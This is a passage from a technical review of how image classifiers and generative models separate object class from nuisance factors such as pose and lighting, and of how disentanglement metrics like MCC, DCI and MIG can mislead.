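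Cunningham tested the method on synthetic data from four known geometries, mostly with 32 factors. It recovered the sources with a correlation of 1.00 in every case, while linear independent component analysis ranged from 0.38 to 0.99 depending on how the coordinates represented the data. But the method used the true distances and density, which nobody has for photographs. It failed when the samples were too far from the starting point. It also needs third derivatives through the whole network, which take too much computation for typical trained networks.

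The approach suits a network's continuous features better than a rendering path, whose entries most very small changes to an image leave unchanged. Near a clear, isolated template, a rendering model's density is nearly a round bell curve of pixel noise. With ordinary pixel distances, all the eigenvalues would be almost equal, so the method would find no preferred axes.

### Which conditions the rendering models meet

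Rendering models don't satisfy the assumptions of the orthogonality theorems, because the models' switches and shifts are discrete and different paths can produce the same image. The closest equivalent to orthogonal effects is two switches drawing patches that share no pixels. Overlapping patches usually aren't orthogonal. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the patches (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.4, 0) share a pixel, and their dot product is 0.24, not zero.

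The switches help fix the meaning of the intermediate images. In many deep mixture models, one layer can mix its latent values and the next can undo the mixing. *Robust Deep Mixture Models* reduces this by making each latent layer smaller than the one below it and fixing the order of certain quantities. In a rendering model, suppose an intermediate image stored the sum and difference of two values instead of the values themselves. The layer below could undo this if both switches were on. But if the original model draws only the first value, no setting of the switches on the sum and difference gives the same result for all values. This rules out such mixtures as long as the training images use every switch setting, but the values could still be reordered or rescaled.

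If the training data label every picture with its correct shape, the class can no longer be X, but the nuisance variable can still be either position or X, since each determines the picture once the shape is known. So even if a network trained on class labels also learns nuisance variables, as Patel and colleagues predicted, the labels don't determine which ones when the templates are free.

The labels also cannot act as an auxiliary variable in the DRM or DRMM, because the distribution of the nuisance values would have to change with the class, and the independent prior makes it the same for every class. The DGM's prior does depend on the class, so labels could in principle help there, but Nguyen and colleagues did not prove that this dependence makes the path identifiable. The shared templates still favour the coding a person would use for small shifts, but the models have no comparable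 restriction for pose and lighting.

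## Generative models trained to separate class from nuisance

A rendering model does not tie any particular latent variable to pose or lighting. Other generative models describe an image with two codes, or lists of numbers, one reserved for the class and the other for everything else. Most of these models use labels to control what each code contains. The second code, which researchers call style, content or the unspecified part, corresponds to the nuisance values on a rendering path.

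### A class variable inside an autoencoder

Many of these models build on the variational autoencoder, which has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. For each latent variable, the encoder computes from the image a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a bell curve of probable values. The decoder produces a picture from values drawn from these curves, one per variable. In a rendering model, the inference steps follow from the generative equations, but here the encoder is a separate network that must be trained along with the decoder.

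If z stands for the latent values, training maximises this quantity for each image:

average of log P(image | z) − KL(encoder's curves, prior)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's curves are from the prior, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one latent variable, it equals (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2. When μ = 0 and σ = 1, the divergence is zero, but the variable carries no information about the image. When μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, it is 3.8, so encoding such a precise value improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than 3.8.

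This objective doesn't determine what each variable stands for. *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) therefore adds an explicit class variable y, independent of z in the prior. For a labelled image, the decoder receives the true class. For an unlabelled one, the encoder estimates the probability of each class, and training averages the objective over the classes with those weights. An unlabelled digit that is probably a 3 but might be an 8 counts mostly as a 3 and a little as an 8. For unlabelled images, the objective also includes a term that rewards uncertainty about the class. Because the decoder receives the class separately, repeating it in z would increase the KL penalty without improving the reconstruction. This discourages the model from encoding the class in z but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

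With 100 labels among 50,000 training digits, the model misclassified 12.0 percent of test digits, against 23.0 percent for a convolutional network. Using features from another variational autoencoder instead of pixels reduced the error to 3.3 percent. Kingma and colleagues also inferred the latent variable z from a test digit, then kept z fixed and changed the class label y, which produced all ten digits in roughly the same handwriting. Training takes more computation as the number of classes grows, because it has to run the decoder once per class for each unlabelled image.

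### Two early designs for faces and toys

Siddharth, Paige and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models*, extended this approach to several labelled factors. They trained a model on photographs of 38 people, using one latent variable for the person's identity and a continuous one for the direction of the light. They supplied labels for six images of each person. The other latent variables had no labels or prescribed meaning. After training, the researchers could change a face's identity or lighting while holding its other inferred values fixed.

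Their framework makes the variables independent in the prior but lets the encoder infer one variable given another, so the variables can be dependent in the posterior.

A variable with 38 possible identities has no value for a new person. Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, had already avoided this limitation by computing the class code from an image as a list of real numbers. Their method only needs to know which training images show the same person or object. For the toy photographs, training works roughly like this:

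1. The encoder computes a class code and a nuisance code for a picture of one toy.
2. The decoder reconstructs the picture from its nuisance code and a class code, which can come from the same picture or from another picture of the same toy.
3. The decoder also combines the nuisance code with the class code of a different toy. A second network, trained to tell real pictures of that toy from generated ones, judges the result.

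Step 2 discourages the class code from recording pose, since the other picture may show the toy from another side. But step 2 alone would let the nuisance code carry everything while the decoder ignored the class code. Step 3 prevents this, because the combined picture would then show the wrong toy. Step 3 uses an adversarial network because, without labels for pose or lighting, the method can't find a real picture of the second toy in the same pose and lighting for comparison.

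Swapping codes between images in the same way also tests the trained model. If the codes are separate, the output should show the object from one image in the pose and lighting of the other. Mathieu and colleagues trained on 25 toys and tested on the other 25. The swaps mostly worked, but image quality was lower than on other datasets, and the model reconstructed planes badly.

They also trained a classifier on each code separately, to predict the toy's category or the person in a photograph. These are its error rates on test images:

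| | From the nuisance code | From the class code | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 79.9% | 13.5% | 80.0% |
| Faces | 96.4% | 0.08% | 96.4% |

The classifier could not predict the class from the nuisance code. This tests for leakage in only one direction, because the classifier was not used to predict pose or lighting from the class code.

### Leakage between the codes

In *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, Gabbay and Hoshen (2019) tested whether a classifier could identify the class from the nuisance code, and the nuisance from the class code. One of their datasets, Cars3D, contains computer-generated pictures of 183 car models, each from 96 viewpoints. For one earlier method, Cycle-VAE, a classifier identified the car from the nuisance code only 8 percent of the time, but the viewpoint from the class code 80 percent of the time. For another, ML-VAE, the figures were 77 and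 96 percent. Guessing would give about 1 percent or less in each case.

Their own method, LORD, reduced both figures to about the level of guessing. LORD first learns a single class code for all pictures of the same car, adjusting it directly instead of computing it from each picture, so the code can't record the viewpoint of any one picture. Each picture also has its own nuisance code, and LORD limits how much information this code can carry by adding a fixed amount of noise and penalising large values. It then trains ordinary encoders to reproduce the codes so that it can handle new images.

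When Gabbay and Hoshen computed both codes with encoders from the start, leakage rose to 92 percent in one direction and 97 percent in the other. They suggest that the first figure rose because even an encoder with random weights gives different cars different nuisance codes, so training has to remove information about the car that is already there. Random codes that don't come from the picture contain no such information.

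LORD needs a class label for every training image, and it separates only the labelled factors from the rest. In one experiment on the toys, each class was a combination of toy, lighting and elevation, which left azimuth as the only nuisance factor.

Another common approach is to make the nuisance codes of all images, taken together, follow a standard bell curve. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026) proved in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* that this can't rule out class information leaking into the nuisance codes. For example, a single nuisance variable could be negative for every 3 and positive for every 8. The two halves can form a perfect bell curve even though the sign reveals the digit.

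To generate an image of a chosen class, these models draw a class code and a nuisance code independently. Bach and colleagues show that the mismatch between such pairs and the pairs that real images produce is the sum of four terms, none of which can be negative:

- the difference between the overall distribution of nuisance codes and its prior
- the information about the class in the nuisance code
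- the difference between the class codes and their prior for each class
- the dependence between the two codes within a class

The pairs match exactly only if all four terms are zero. The last term matters if, for example, both codes record how far a 7 leans. Drawing the codes separately can then produce a pair with conflicting leans, even if the nuisance code contains no information about which digit it is.

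The model they studied most closely did well on ordinary checks even though it separated class from nuisance poorly. On handwritten digits, its class codes gave 99.15 percent clustering accuracy, and its reconstructions were nearly perfect. But when the researchers used it to generate a particular digit, an independent classifier recognised the requested digit only 16 percent of the time. When they combined the class code of one digit with the nuisance code of a different digit, the output matched the digit that supplied the nuisance code 96.5 percent of the time, so the decoder was taking the digit's identity mostly from the wrong code. The swapped pairs were unlike anything in training, which may partly explain this result. But when the researchers moved the nuisance code gradually towards that of another digit, the identity switched well before the pair became as unusual as a full swap.

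An adversarial penalty on class information lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on the nuisance code from 100 to 21 percent (chance is 10 percent), but it did not reduce the dependence between the codes within a class. Bach and colleagues also repaired generation without retraining by drawing the nuisance code from a range typical of the requested class. The success rate rose from 16 to 97 percent on handwritten digits, but only from 9 to 41 percent on CIFAR-10. This repair improves the images, but the nuisance code still depends on the class.

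Leakage also remains a problem in models that separate a picture's subject from its artistic style. *SCFlow* (2025) describes a model that merges subject and style codes, and recovers the separate codes when run in reverse. The paper reports that the recovered style is free of any specific subject, but *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) finds that SCFlow's style codes still contain traces of the objects in the picture.

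### When class and nuisance go together in the data

Labels for one factor don't help much if another factor always accompanies it. In *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022) coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour throughout the training set. They tested several variational autoencoders on new combinations of digit and colour. The models sometimes reconstructed a digit in its training colour. In three-dimensional scenes, they more often got the colour right but replaced the object with the shape that usually had that colour.

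In the training images, digit and colour each predicted the other, so an encoder could record only one of them. To correct this, Shao and colleagues added 600 examples to the 60,000 training images. Some were pairs that shared one factor and differed in the others, and training pulled together their codes for the shared factor. Other examples were labelled, and training used the labels to make a factor predictable from its own part of the code but not from the rest. The added examples covered only one row and one column of the ten-by-ten grid of digits and colours, but the model learned to generate the whole grid. However, the researchers had to know which correlation was misleading and obtain examples that broke it.

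*Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors* (Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed, 2022) presents a method that needs less information about the nuisance factors. It trains on class labels and on pairs of images labelled with how many factors differ, but not which ones. If two factors differ, the method finds the two nuisance entries that differ most between the images' codes and swaps all the other entries. The reconstructions should stay the same, because the swapped entries should be equal. On coloured digits, worst-case accuracy rose from 66 percent for an ordinary baseline to 90 percent, and average accuracy rose from 95 to 98 percent. The gains on two other datasets were much smaller, and on one of them average accuracy fell slightly.

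### Twenty codes without labels

Some recent image models use no factor labels. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that infers 20 vectors, called tokens, from each image and uses them to control an image generator. The generator is trained by flow matching, which teaches a network to turn random noise into an image by moving it in a straight line. If one entry starts at 0.2 in the noise and should end at 1.0, its velocity is 0.8 all the way, and the network learns to predict that velocity from any point on the line. The model works on a compressed version of the image produced by an existing network.

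The tokens enter the generator through cross-attention, so each location uses a weighted mixture of all the tokens. Training the generator and the token encoder together makes the tokens informative, but several could still carry the same information. The model therefore divides the predicted velocity at each location among the tokens, in shares that add up to 1, and penalises any two tokens whose portions point in similar directions.

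For example, take two locations, each with a velocity of 1. If two tokens split both locations equally, their shares are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty is highest. If each token takes one location, the shares are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the penalty is zero. Because shares can't be negative, the penalty is zero only when the tokens act in different places. It makes sense that this would separate the colour of a wall from the colour of a floor, but it is less clear why it should separate an object's shape from its colour, since both affect the same pixels.

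In tests on computer-generated scenes, Chi and colleagues replaced one token of an image with the corresponding token from another. The wall colour or the object's shape changed to match the second image, while the remaining attributes stayed largely the same. The researchers present these swaps as qualitative evidence. On scenes with seven known factors, the model scored 0.71 on a disentanglement measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier diffusion model and 0.30 for the best variational autoencoder. Removing the penalty lowered the score to 0.64, and replacing cross-attention with a simpler mechanism lowered it to 0.44. The attention to separate tokens therefore seems to contribute more to the score than the penalty does.

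On photographs of celebrities, the generated images were clearly better than those of earlier models, but the advantage in matching tokens to facial attributes (0.913 against 0.905) was smaller than the variation between runs. The tokens also have no names, so someone has to swap them and look at the results to find out what each one does. Separation without labels isn't guaranteed in general, so a new dataset could give tokens that mix several factors. Using 30 tokens instead of 10 raised the score on the seven-factor scenes from 0.65 to 0.76 but spread the information about each factor over more tokens.

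Object-centric models instead give each object in an image its own vector, called a slot, so they can represent scenes with several objects, for which a single class variable is not enough. Nguyen, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment*, combine slots with a pretrained diffusion model. They found that slots tend to mix information from different objects, and added spare slots to absorb information that belongs to none of the objects. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the spare slots and a second training objective together improved a measure of how well slots pick out objects by 6.1 percent.

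*LinSlot* (2026) looks for attributes inside the slots with a swap test, in which two objects in the same picture exchange one block of their codes, such as the block for colour or size. The swap worked on simple scenes for all the models compared. On a harder set, even the best training run of an earlier model, SysBinder, had trouble with size, which has no entry in a rendering path.

### A few codes or thousands of local choices

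These models describe an image with far fewer parts than a rendering path:

| Model | What it infers from an image | Information about the factors in training |
|---|---|---|
| Kingma and colleagues, digits | A class and 50 numbers | Class labels for some images |
| Mathieu and colleagues, toys | 64 numbers for the class and 512 for the rest | Which images show the same toy |
| Chi and colleagues, scenes | 20 vectors | None |
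| Rendering model, digits | A class, plus a switch and a shift at each of 8,192 locations in one layer alone | Class labels for some or all images |

A short code is not necessarily easier to interpret. The 512 nuisance numbers for a toy can mix azimuth with lighting in any way, and Mathieu and colleagues did not try to separate the two. A labelled variable, such as lighting direction in the face model, has a name, and changing it affects the whole face consistently. The same change to a rendering path could require new switches and shifts in hundreds of places.

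However, each entry in a rendering path has an effect that can be calculated exactly. Turning on a switch adds a known template to the next image down, at a known place and strength. The effect of changing a token or a nuisance number depends on a large decoder, and usually the only way to find it is to try the change.

The swap test applies to rendering models as well. In the earlier one-dimensional DGM layer, the coarse image is (0.6, 0.8) for class A and (0.8, 0.6) for class B, and the template is (1, 0.5). Suppose one image shows class A with only the first switch on, and another shows class B with both switches on and the second patch shifted:

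| Class | Switches and shifts | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | From image A | (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0) |
| B | From image B | (0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3) |
| B | From image A | (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0) |

The swapped picture in the last row has the class of image B but looks much more like image A, with a squared distance of 0.05 to A and 0.45 to B. If the switches in a trained model vary with the digit in this way, combining the class template of a 3 with the path inferred from a 7 could produce something close to a 7. The digits that the DGM redrew from their own classes and paths can't show whether this happens, just as good reconstructions didn't reveal the leakage that Bach and colleagues found.

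## What measurements of disentanglement show

Patel and colleagues tested their claim on an ordinary trained classifier, not on a rendering path. Their theory predicts that a network trained only to name objects will also learn about pose, location and lighting, so they tried to read those factors from the classifier's layers.

### Decoding factors layer by layer

In the 2015 experiment, Patel and colleagues generated images with computer graphics, which let them set the pose, location and lighting exactly. They trained a five-layer max-out network to name the objects. Each unit in a max-out network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could recover each factor from each layer's activations.

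They did this for two sets of images. For planes, they tried to recover the object's identity, slant, tilt, three-dimensional position and a quantity labelled "energy", presumably the strength of the light. For a more varied set of natural-looking objects, they tried to recover identity, slant, tilt, and horizontal and vertical position.

Accuracy for identity rose with depth, while accuracy for the nuisance factors rose over the early layers and then fell. Patel and colleagues interpret the rise as disentangling and the fall as the network discarding nuisance factors that are no longer needed. They also found that images with more nuisance factors needed more layers, which they call "strong evidence that depth is necessary". They plot the accuracies but don't give the values in the text. Their 2016 paper describes the same test, with cars and cats as example objects, and draws the same conclusions.

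The rise in accuracy supports the prediction. Every layer is computed from the pixels, so no layer can contain information about pose that the image lacks. Higher accuracy therefore means that the network has rearranged the information so that a weighted sum can extract it, although nobody trained it to do so.

However, Patel and colleagues don't report a comparison with an untrained network of the same design, and random filters followed by a maximum might also make some factors easier to read. The conclusion about depth is even weaker, because the two sets of images differ in their objects as well as in the number of nuisance factors.

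The nuisance factors were already becoming harder to read from the activations near the top of the network, which is a difficulty for the original claim that the disentangled representation is in the second-to-last layer. The theory should predict this decline for activations, since the nuisance values are in the choices that pooling discards. But the experiment didn't examine those choices, so it didn't test the path itself.

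In their 2016 work on semi-supervised learning, Nguyen and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to a DRMM. They trained it on synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10 but have labels for the object's orientation and location, and compared it with ordinary convolutional networks. They concluded, again from linear decoding, that the DRMM disentangles these factors over multiple layers.

Patel and colleagues also cite images that other researchers had optimised to maximise the score for one class. These images tend to show the object several times in different poses. The rendering model predicts this, because each image patch can match the class template using the nuisance values that fit it best. Patel and colleagues call the images "strong confirming evidence" that the network contains a mixture over poses. But any network that adds up evidence from many locations will give a higher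 score to an image with several copies of a distinctive part of the object, so the images fit other explanations equally well.

### Reading two factors from mixed entries

Let p be an object's position, with −1 for left and 1 for right, and let l be the lighting, with −1 for dim and 1 for bright. All four combinations are equally common. One network stores p and l separately. Another stores their sum and difference:

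| Position p | Lighting l | r₁ = p + l | r₂ = p − l |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A linear classifier can recover both factors perfectly from the second network, because (r₁ + r₂)/2 is the position and (r₁ − r₂)/2 is the lighting. But each entry mixes the two factors, so brightening the light changes both entries. The classifier learns weights that undo the mixing, so its accuracy is the same for both networks.

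Decoding also can't distinguish natural factors from artificial ones. In the earlier example of a bar or a dot on the left or right, with four pixels x₁ to x₄, the sum x₂ + x₄ is 1 for a bar and 0 for a dot, and x₃ is 1 on the right and 0 on the left. The artificial variable X, "shape XOR position", is just as easy to decode because it equals x₁ − x₂ + x₄. All three are linearly decodable from the raw pixels, before any network has processed them.

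A test of disentanglement therefore also has to check whether each factor is absent from the parts of the representation that shouldn't encode it. Gabbay and Hoshen did this with their class and nuisance codes. Patel and colleagues gave their classifier a whole layer at once, so their test can't show whether different parts of the layer encode different factors.

### Position information in feature maps

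In a later study, *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), Islam, Jia and Bruce found a kind of position information that the rendering models don't predict. They froze the weights of two networks trained to classify photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They then combined feature maps from five stages of each network and trained one small convolutional layer to turn them into a target picture. In one experiment, the target was a smooth left-to-right gradient, the same for every photograph.

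A 3 by 3 filter sees only a small patch, so one might expect it to respond to an edge in the same way wherever the edge is. It should then be impossible to produce the gradient. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and true gradients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship:

| | From pixels alone | From VGG16 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, photographs | 0.012 | 0.742 | 0.933 |
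| Top to bottom, photographs | 0.131 | 0.816 | 0.951 |
| Left to right, all-black image | 0.0 | 0.751 | 0.987 |

The result for the black image is the most informative, because a black image has no content that could indicate position. Islam and colleagues attribute the position information to zero-padding, the common practice of surrounding an image or feature map with zeros so that filters can be applied at its edges. The padding makes features near the border differ from those in the middle, and later layers can spread this difference inwards.

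These numbers show that a network's features can reveal where in the frame they are. They don't show that the network represents an object's position, let alone in a separate entry, since the target was the same for every photograph. In the derivation of the rendering models, a convolutional layer treats all locations alike, so the information about a feature's location comes from a detail of how people build networks, not from the inferred path.

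The measurement also depends on the decoder. Using three convolutional layers instead of one raised the left-to-right result for VGG16 from 0.742 to 0.830, with no change to the network under study.

### Three disentanglement scores

Disentanglement scores compare the entries of a representation with known factors. Unlike a decoder's accuracy, they depend on which entries contain the information. In the formulas below, K is the number of factors, v_k is factor k, and r_j is entry j of the representation.

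The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different entry, choosing the pairs that give the highest average correlation:

MCC = average over k of |correlation(v_k, its paired entry)|

In the mixed representation above, r₁ has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both position and lighting. The correlations for r₂ have the same magnitude, so the MCC is about 0.71 however the entries are paired.

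DCI disentanglement comes from a set of three scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts by training a model to predict each factor and recording R_jk, the importance of entry j for predicting factor k. Dividing R_jk by the total importance of entry j gives the share P_jk, and the score for the entry is:

D_j = 1 + sum over k of P_jk · log_K(P_jk)

The full score is the average of D_j, weighted by each entry's total importance. In the example, r₁ and r₂ are equally important for both factors, so every share is 0.5 and each entry scores 1 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

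The mutual information gap (MIG) uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing an entry reduces uncertainty about a factor. For each factor, it compares the two most informative entries:

MIG = average over k of (highest information − second-highest information) / uncertainty of v_k

Position has 1 bit of entropy. Half the time, r₁ is −2 or 2, which determines the position, and half the time it is 0, which gives no information about it, so r₁ provides 0.5 bits on average. r₂ provides the same amount, so the gap is zero. The gap for lighting is also zero.

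| | Separate: p, l | Mixed: p + l, p − l |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decoding accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 |

All three scores distinguish the two representations, but their scales differ. Here, two factors mixed as thoroughly as possible still give an MCC of 0.71. An equal mixture of K independent factors has a correlation of 1/√K with each factor, so the same MCC can indicate different degrees of mixing in datasets with different numbers of factors.

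### How the scores fail

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested these scores on representations they constructed by formula, so they knew exactly how each one mixed the factors. Because they didn't train any networks, failed training couldn't explain a misleading score. Most tests used 1,000 samples and five factors.

When the factors were strongly correlated, the MCC reached 0.97 for an entangled representation. If bright objects are nearly always on the right, an entry that tracks a blend of position and lighting also tracks each one. For example, suppose the two entries are 2p + l and p + 2l, where p is position, l is lighting and ρ is the correlation between them. The MCC is then (2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ), which is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9.

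The MCC can also err in the opposite direction. For p + l and p − l, it falls from 0.71 to 0.60 when ρ rises to 0.9. In both cases, the score changes although the representation does not. DCI disentanglement stays low for entangled representations, but Joshi and colleagues found that it drops close to zero with even moderate mixing, so it is little help in judging which of two imperfect representations is better.

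The MCC can also be high when a representation is missing factors. If a representation has fewer entries than there are factors, the average covers only the factors matched to an entry, so a representation that kept one factor out of ten scored a perfect 1. This matters for classifiers, which may keep the class and discard the other factors.

Other scores do penalise missing factors, but sometimes wrongly. For example, an object's true size and distance determine its apparent size, so a representation that stores true size and distance loses no information by omitting apparent size. Joshi and colleagues found that existing scores couldn't detect this kind of redundancy, where two or more factors jointly determine another.

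Both metrics also have problems when a representation has more entries than factors. When the researchers spread each factor over more entries without mixing it with any other, the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two entries per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because the MCC counts only one entry per factor. DCI disentanglement handled this case well, but for a representation that mixed all the factors in every entry, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 entries per factor to about 0.80 with ten.

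Even random numbers can score well when there are few samples. With two samples per entry and as many entries as factors, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting the MCC with fewer than about ten samples per entry, and recommend always reporting a random representation's score for comparison.

R² was the most reliable measure with correlated factors and random entries. It is the share of a factor's variance that a linear regression on all the entries can explain. Because this is a form of linear decoding, R² can't detect the mixing and is 1 for both representations in the table above. In a review of 62 papers on recovering latent factors, Joshi and colleagues found that 25 used the MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

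### Scoring a rendering path

The published evidence on rendering models includes no disentanglement score for a path. The appendices of the 2016 paper by Patel and colleagues contain derivations, learned filters, redrawn digits and tables of classification errors. Apart from redrawn digits, the experiments on the DGM also focus on classification. DCI and the MIG date from 2018, so they were available for the 2019 DGM paper but not for the earlier papers.

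Scoring a path would first require settling several questions, including how to encode variables that have no natural order. If the four possible shifts were numbered from 1 to 4, the correlations would depend on the numbering. Two variables, one for left or right and one for up or down, would be more sensible. Azimuth also needs care, because 340 degrees and 0 degrees are adjacent on the circle but at opposite ends of a numerical scale.

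Mutual information doesn't depend on the numbering, but it is limited by the number of values a shift can take. A shift with four values can provide at most 2 bits, while an azimuth with 18 equally likely values has an entropy of 4.17 bits. Even a shift devoted entirely to azimuth could therefore contribute at most 2/4.17, or 0.48, to the MIG.

The most important decision is which entries to group together. Suppose an object can be in any of ten places, and the path has an entry for each place that is on only when the object is there. Together, the ten entries record the position perfectly, but the best correlation between any one entry and the place number is only 0.52, so the MCC would be low. Treating the ten entries as one part solves this problem, but researchers have to choose the group before the test. Otherwise, with thousands of entries to choose from, they could almost always find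 a group that fits.

Some entries also have no meaning for a given image, such as the shift at a switched-off location. Treating these as missing would be better than scoring them as if the model had inferred them.

A layer with 8,192 locations has 16,384 switches and shifts. By the rule of ten samples per entry, testing it would take about 164,000 images, but the toy photographs cover only 48,600 combinations of toy, camera angle and lighting. This rule may be too strict for long representations. Joshi and colleagues estimate that the MCC of random entries grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n), where m is the number of entries and n the number of samples. For 16,384 entries, this gives about 0.20 with 500 images and 0.02 with 48,600, so the number of images matters much more than the ratio of images to entries. Because the estimate assumes independent entries and a path's entries are not independent,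 a safer check is to shuffle the paths among the images and recalculate the score.

The analysis by Joshi and colleagues doesn't cover discrete factors, so even a carefully prepared score would be hard to interpret. Comparing pairs of rendered images would be a more direct test. If two images differ only in lighting, one can list the path entries that change and check whether the same entries also change between two images that differ only in position. In the earlier eight-pixel example, this test would have shown that the fine shift changed both when the whole object moved and when its shape changed.

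### What the classification results measure

The rendering models' best-known results are classification error rates. In their 2016 work on semi-supervised learning, Nguyen and colleagues trained a five-layer DRMM on the 60,000 MNIST training images, with labels for only 100 of them. It misclassified 57 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.57 percent. The best competing method in their comparison, a generative adversarial network, misclassified 0.93 percent.

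Most of this success came from one addition to the training objective:

| Training | Error with 100 labels |
|---|---|
| DRMM without either penalty | 13.41% |
| With a penalty on negative intermediate images | 12.28% |
| With a penalty on the predicted class probabilities | 1.36% |
| With both | 0.57% |

The second penalty is the KL divergence between the predicted class probabilities and their prior. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it probably works by helping to disentangle the variation in the data, and cite experiments in which a similar penalty did so for continuous latent variables. But their formula contains only the class probabilities. With ten equally likely digits, the penalty is zero when the model gives each digit a probability of 10 percent and largest when the model is certain. It therefore discourages overconfident class predictions and does not directly constrain the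 switches and shifts.

The results do show that the model can learn from unlabelled images. When Patel and colleagues trained a five-layer DRMM with all 60,000 labels and no reconstruction objective, its error was 0.89 percent, slightly above the 0.81 percent of a comparable convolutional network. Adding the reconstruction objective lowered it to 0.51 percent. Learning to reconstruct digits seems to help the model classify them, which is good evidence that the class at the top of the path corresponds to something real.

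Low classification error is not evidence about the rest of the rendering path. Shape labels for the bar and the dot do not determine whether the nuisance variable is position or X, and both versions would have the same classification error. A classifier could also reach zero error after discarding every nuisance factor. The adversarial network's number of misclassified test digits was within 36 of the DRMM's, although it did not infer a rendering path.

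The DGM also led to a new training method. Nguyen and colleagues added a second branch to the network that uses minimum pooling and learns to lower the probability of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, this reduced the DGM's error from 14.18 to 12.50 percent. It also reduced the error of a large standard classifier from 2.56 to 2.30 percent when all the labels were available. The theory was therefore useful for designing networks, including one not built as a rendering model.

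## How the path compares with convolutional features

If a network's forward pass performs inference in a rendering model, the rendering path and the network's features come from the same computation, so the path can't contain anything the network didn't compute. It could still be a more useful record of that computation than the activations, or easier for a person to read.

### Scores and winning choices

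Patel and colleagues describe the forward pass as message passing, in which each level of the model sends a set of numbers, its feature maps, to the level above. Each number is a score for a hypothesis, such as "there is a vertical edge here", based on how well the best choices at the levels below fit the image. The path records those choices.

The feature maps from before pooling determine the winning switches and shifts, so the path adds no information to a complete record of every layer. It does add information to the pooled features that a classifier passes on.

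Unlike convolutional features, the path leaves out match strength, which makes it convenient for anyone who only wants to know where a feature is. But this also means that, in a pooling window with two positions, match strengths of (0.49, 0.50) and (0, 0.50) produce the same path entry, although the first pair is nearly a tie.

Some networks already use the winning positions separately from the features. *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information* (Zhao and Itti, 2016) describes an earlier design, the stacked what-where autoencoder. Each of its pooling layers sends the features upward and their positions across to the matching layer of a decoder, which uses the positions to reconstruct the image. As with the DGM's redrawn digits, using the positions for reconstruction doesn't make them factors a person would name.

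Nguyen and colleagues also interpret the network's bias terms as top-down messages that correct local estimates using information about the whole image. This is hard to accept for an ordinary network because its biases are fixed after training. They can encode what is usual across images, but nothing about the particular image being processed.

### The path's template is a gradient

Once inference has settled every switch and shift, only multiplication and addition remain, so each class score is a linear function of the pixels (plus a constant if the network has biases). The one-dimensional DGM layer from earlier shows what the coefficients are. Its template is (1, 0.5), and the coarse image for class A is (0.6, 0.8). For the image (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4), inference turned both switches on and shifted the second patch. With those choices fixed, the score for class A is:

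0.6 × (x₁ + 0.5x₂) + 0.8 × (x₃ + 0.5x₄) = 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.8x₃ + 0.4x₄

The four coefficients form the gradient of the score, which shows how the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. They are also exactly the image the model renders for class A along this path. The gradient and the image match because the upward pass multiplies by the transposes of the rendering matrices, and taking the gradient transposes them back.

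The gradient stays the same until one of the choices changes. Suppose the second pixel gets brighter. The match for the shifted patch stays at 1.00, while the match for the unshifted patch is x₂ + 0.4, so the unshifted patch wins once x₂ passes 0.6:

| Second pixel | Second patch | Gradient for class A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Shifted | (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Above 0.6 | Not shifted | (0.6, 1.1, 0.4, 0) |

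The score is 1.34 at the crossover with either path, so it doesn't jump. Only its slope changes.

### Splines and saliency maps

None of this requires a generative model. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, proved a general version using splines, which are functions made of simple pieces joined together. Their result covers networks built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, including residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers. Such a network divides the space of possible images into regions. Within a region, the score for class c is:

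score = ⟨A_c, image⟩ + b_c

A_c is a template with as many entries as the image, b_c is a constant, and both can change from one region to the next. All images with the same switches and shifts share one such formula. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still treats the spline account as a way to analyse what happens inside a network.

Researchers had already been computing the template for years as a type of saliency map. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a class score, and is commonly made by taking the score's gradient. Balestriero and Baraniuk point out that such a map is exact for a piecewise linear network, but only an approximation for one with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

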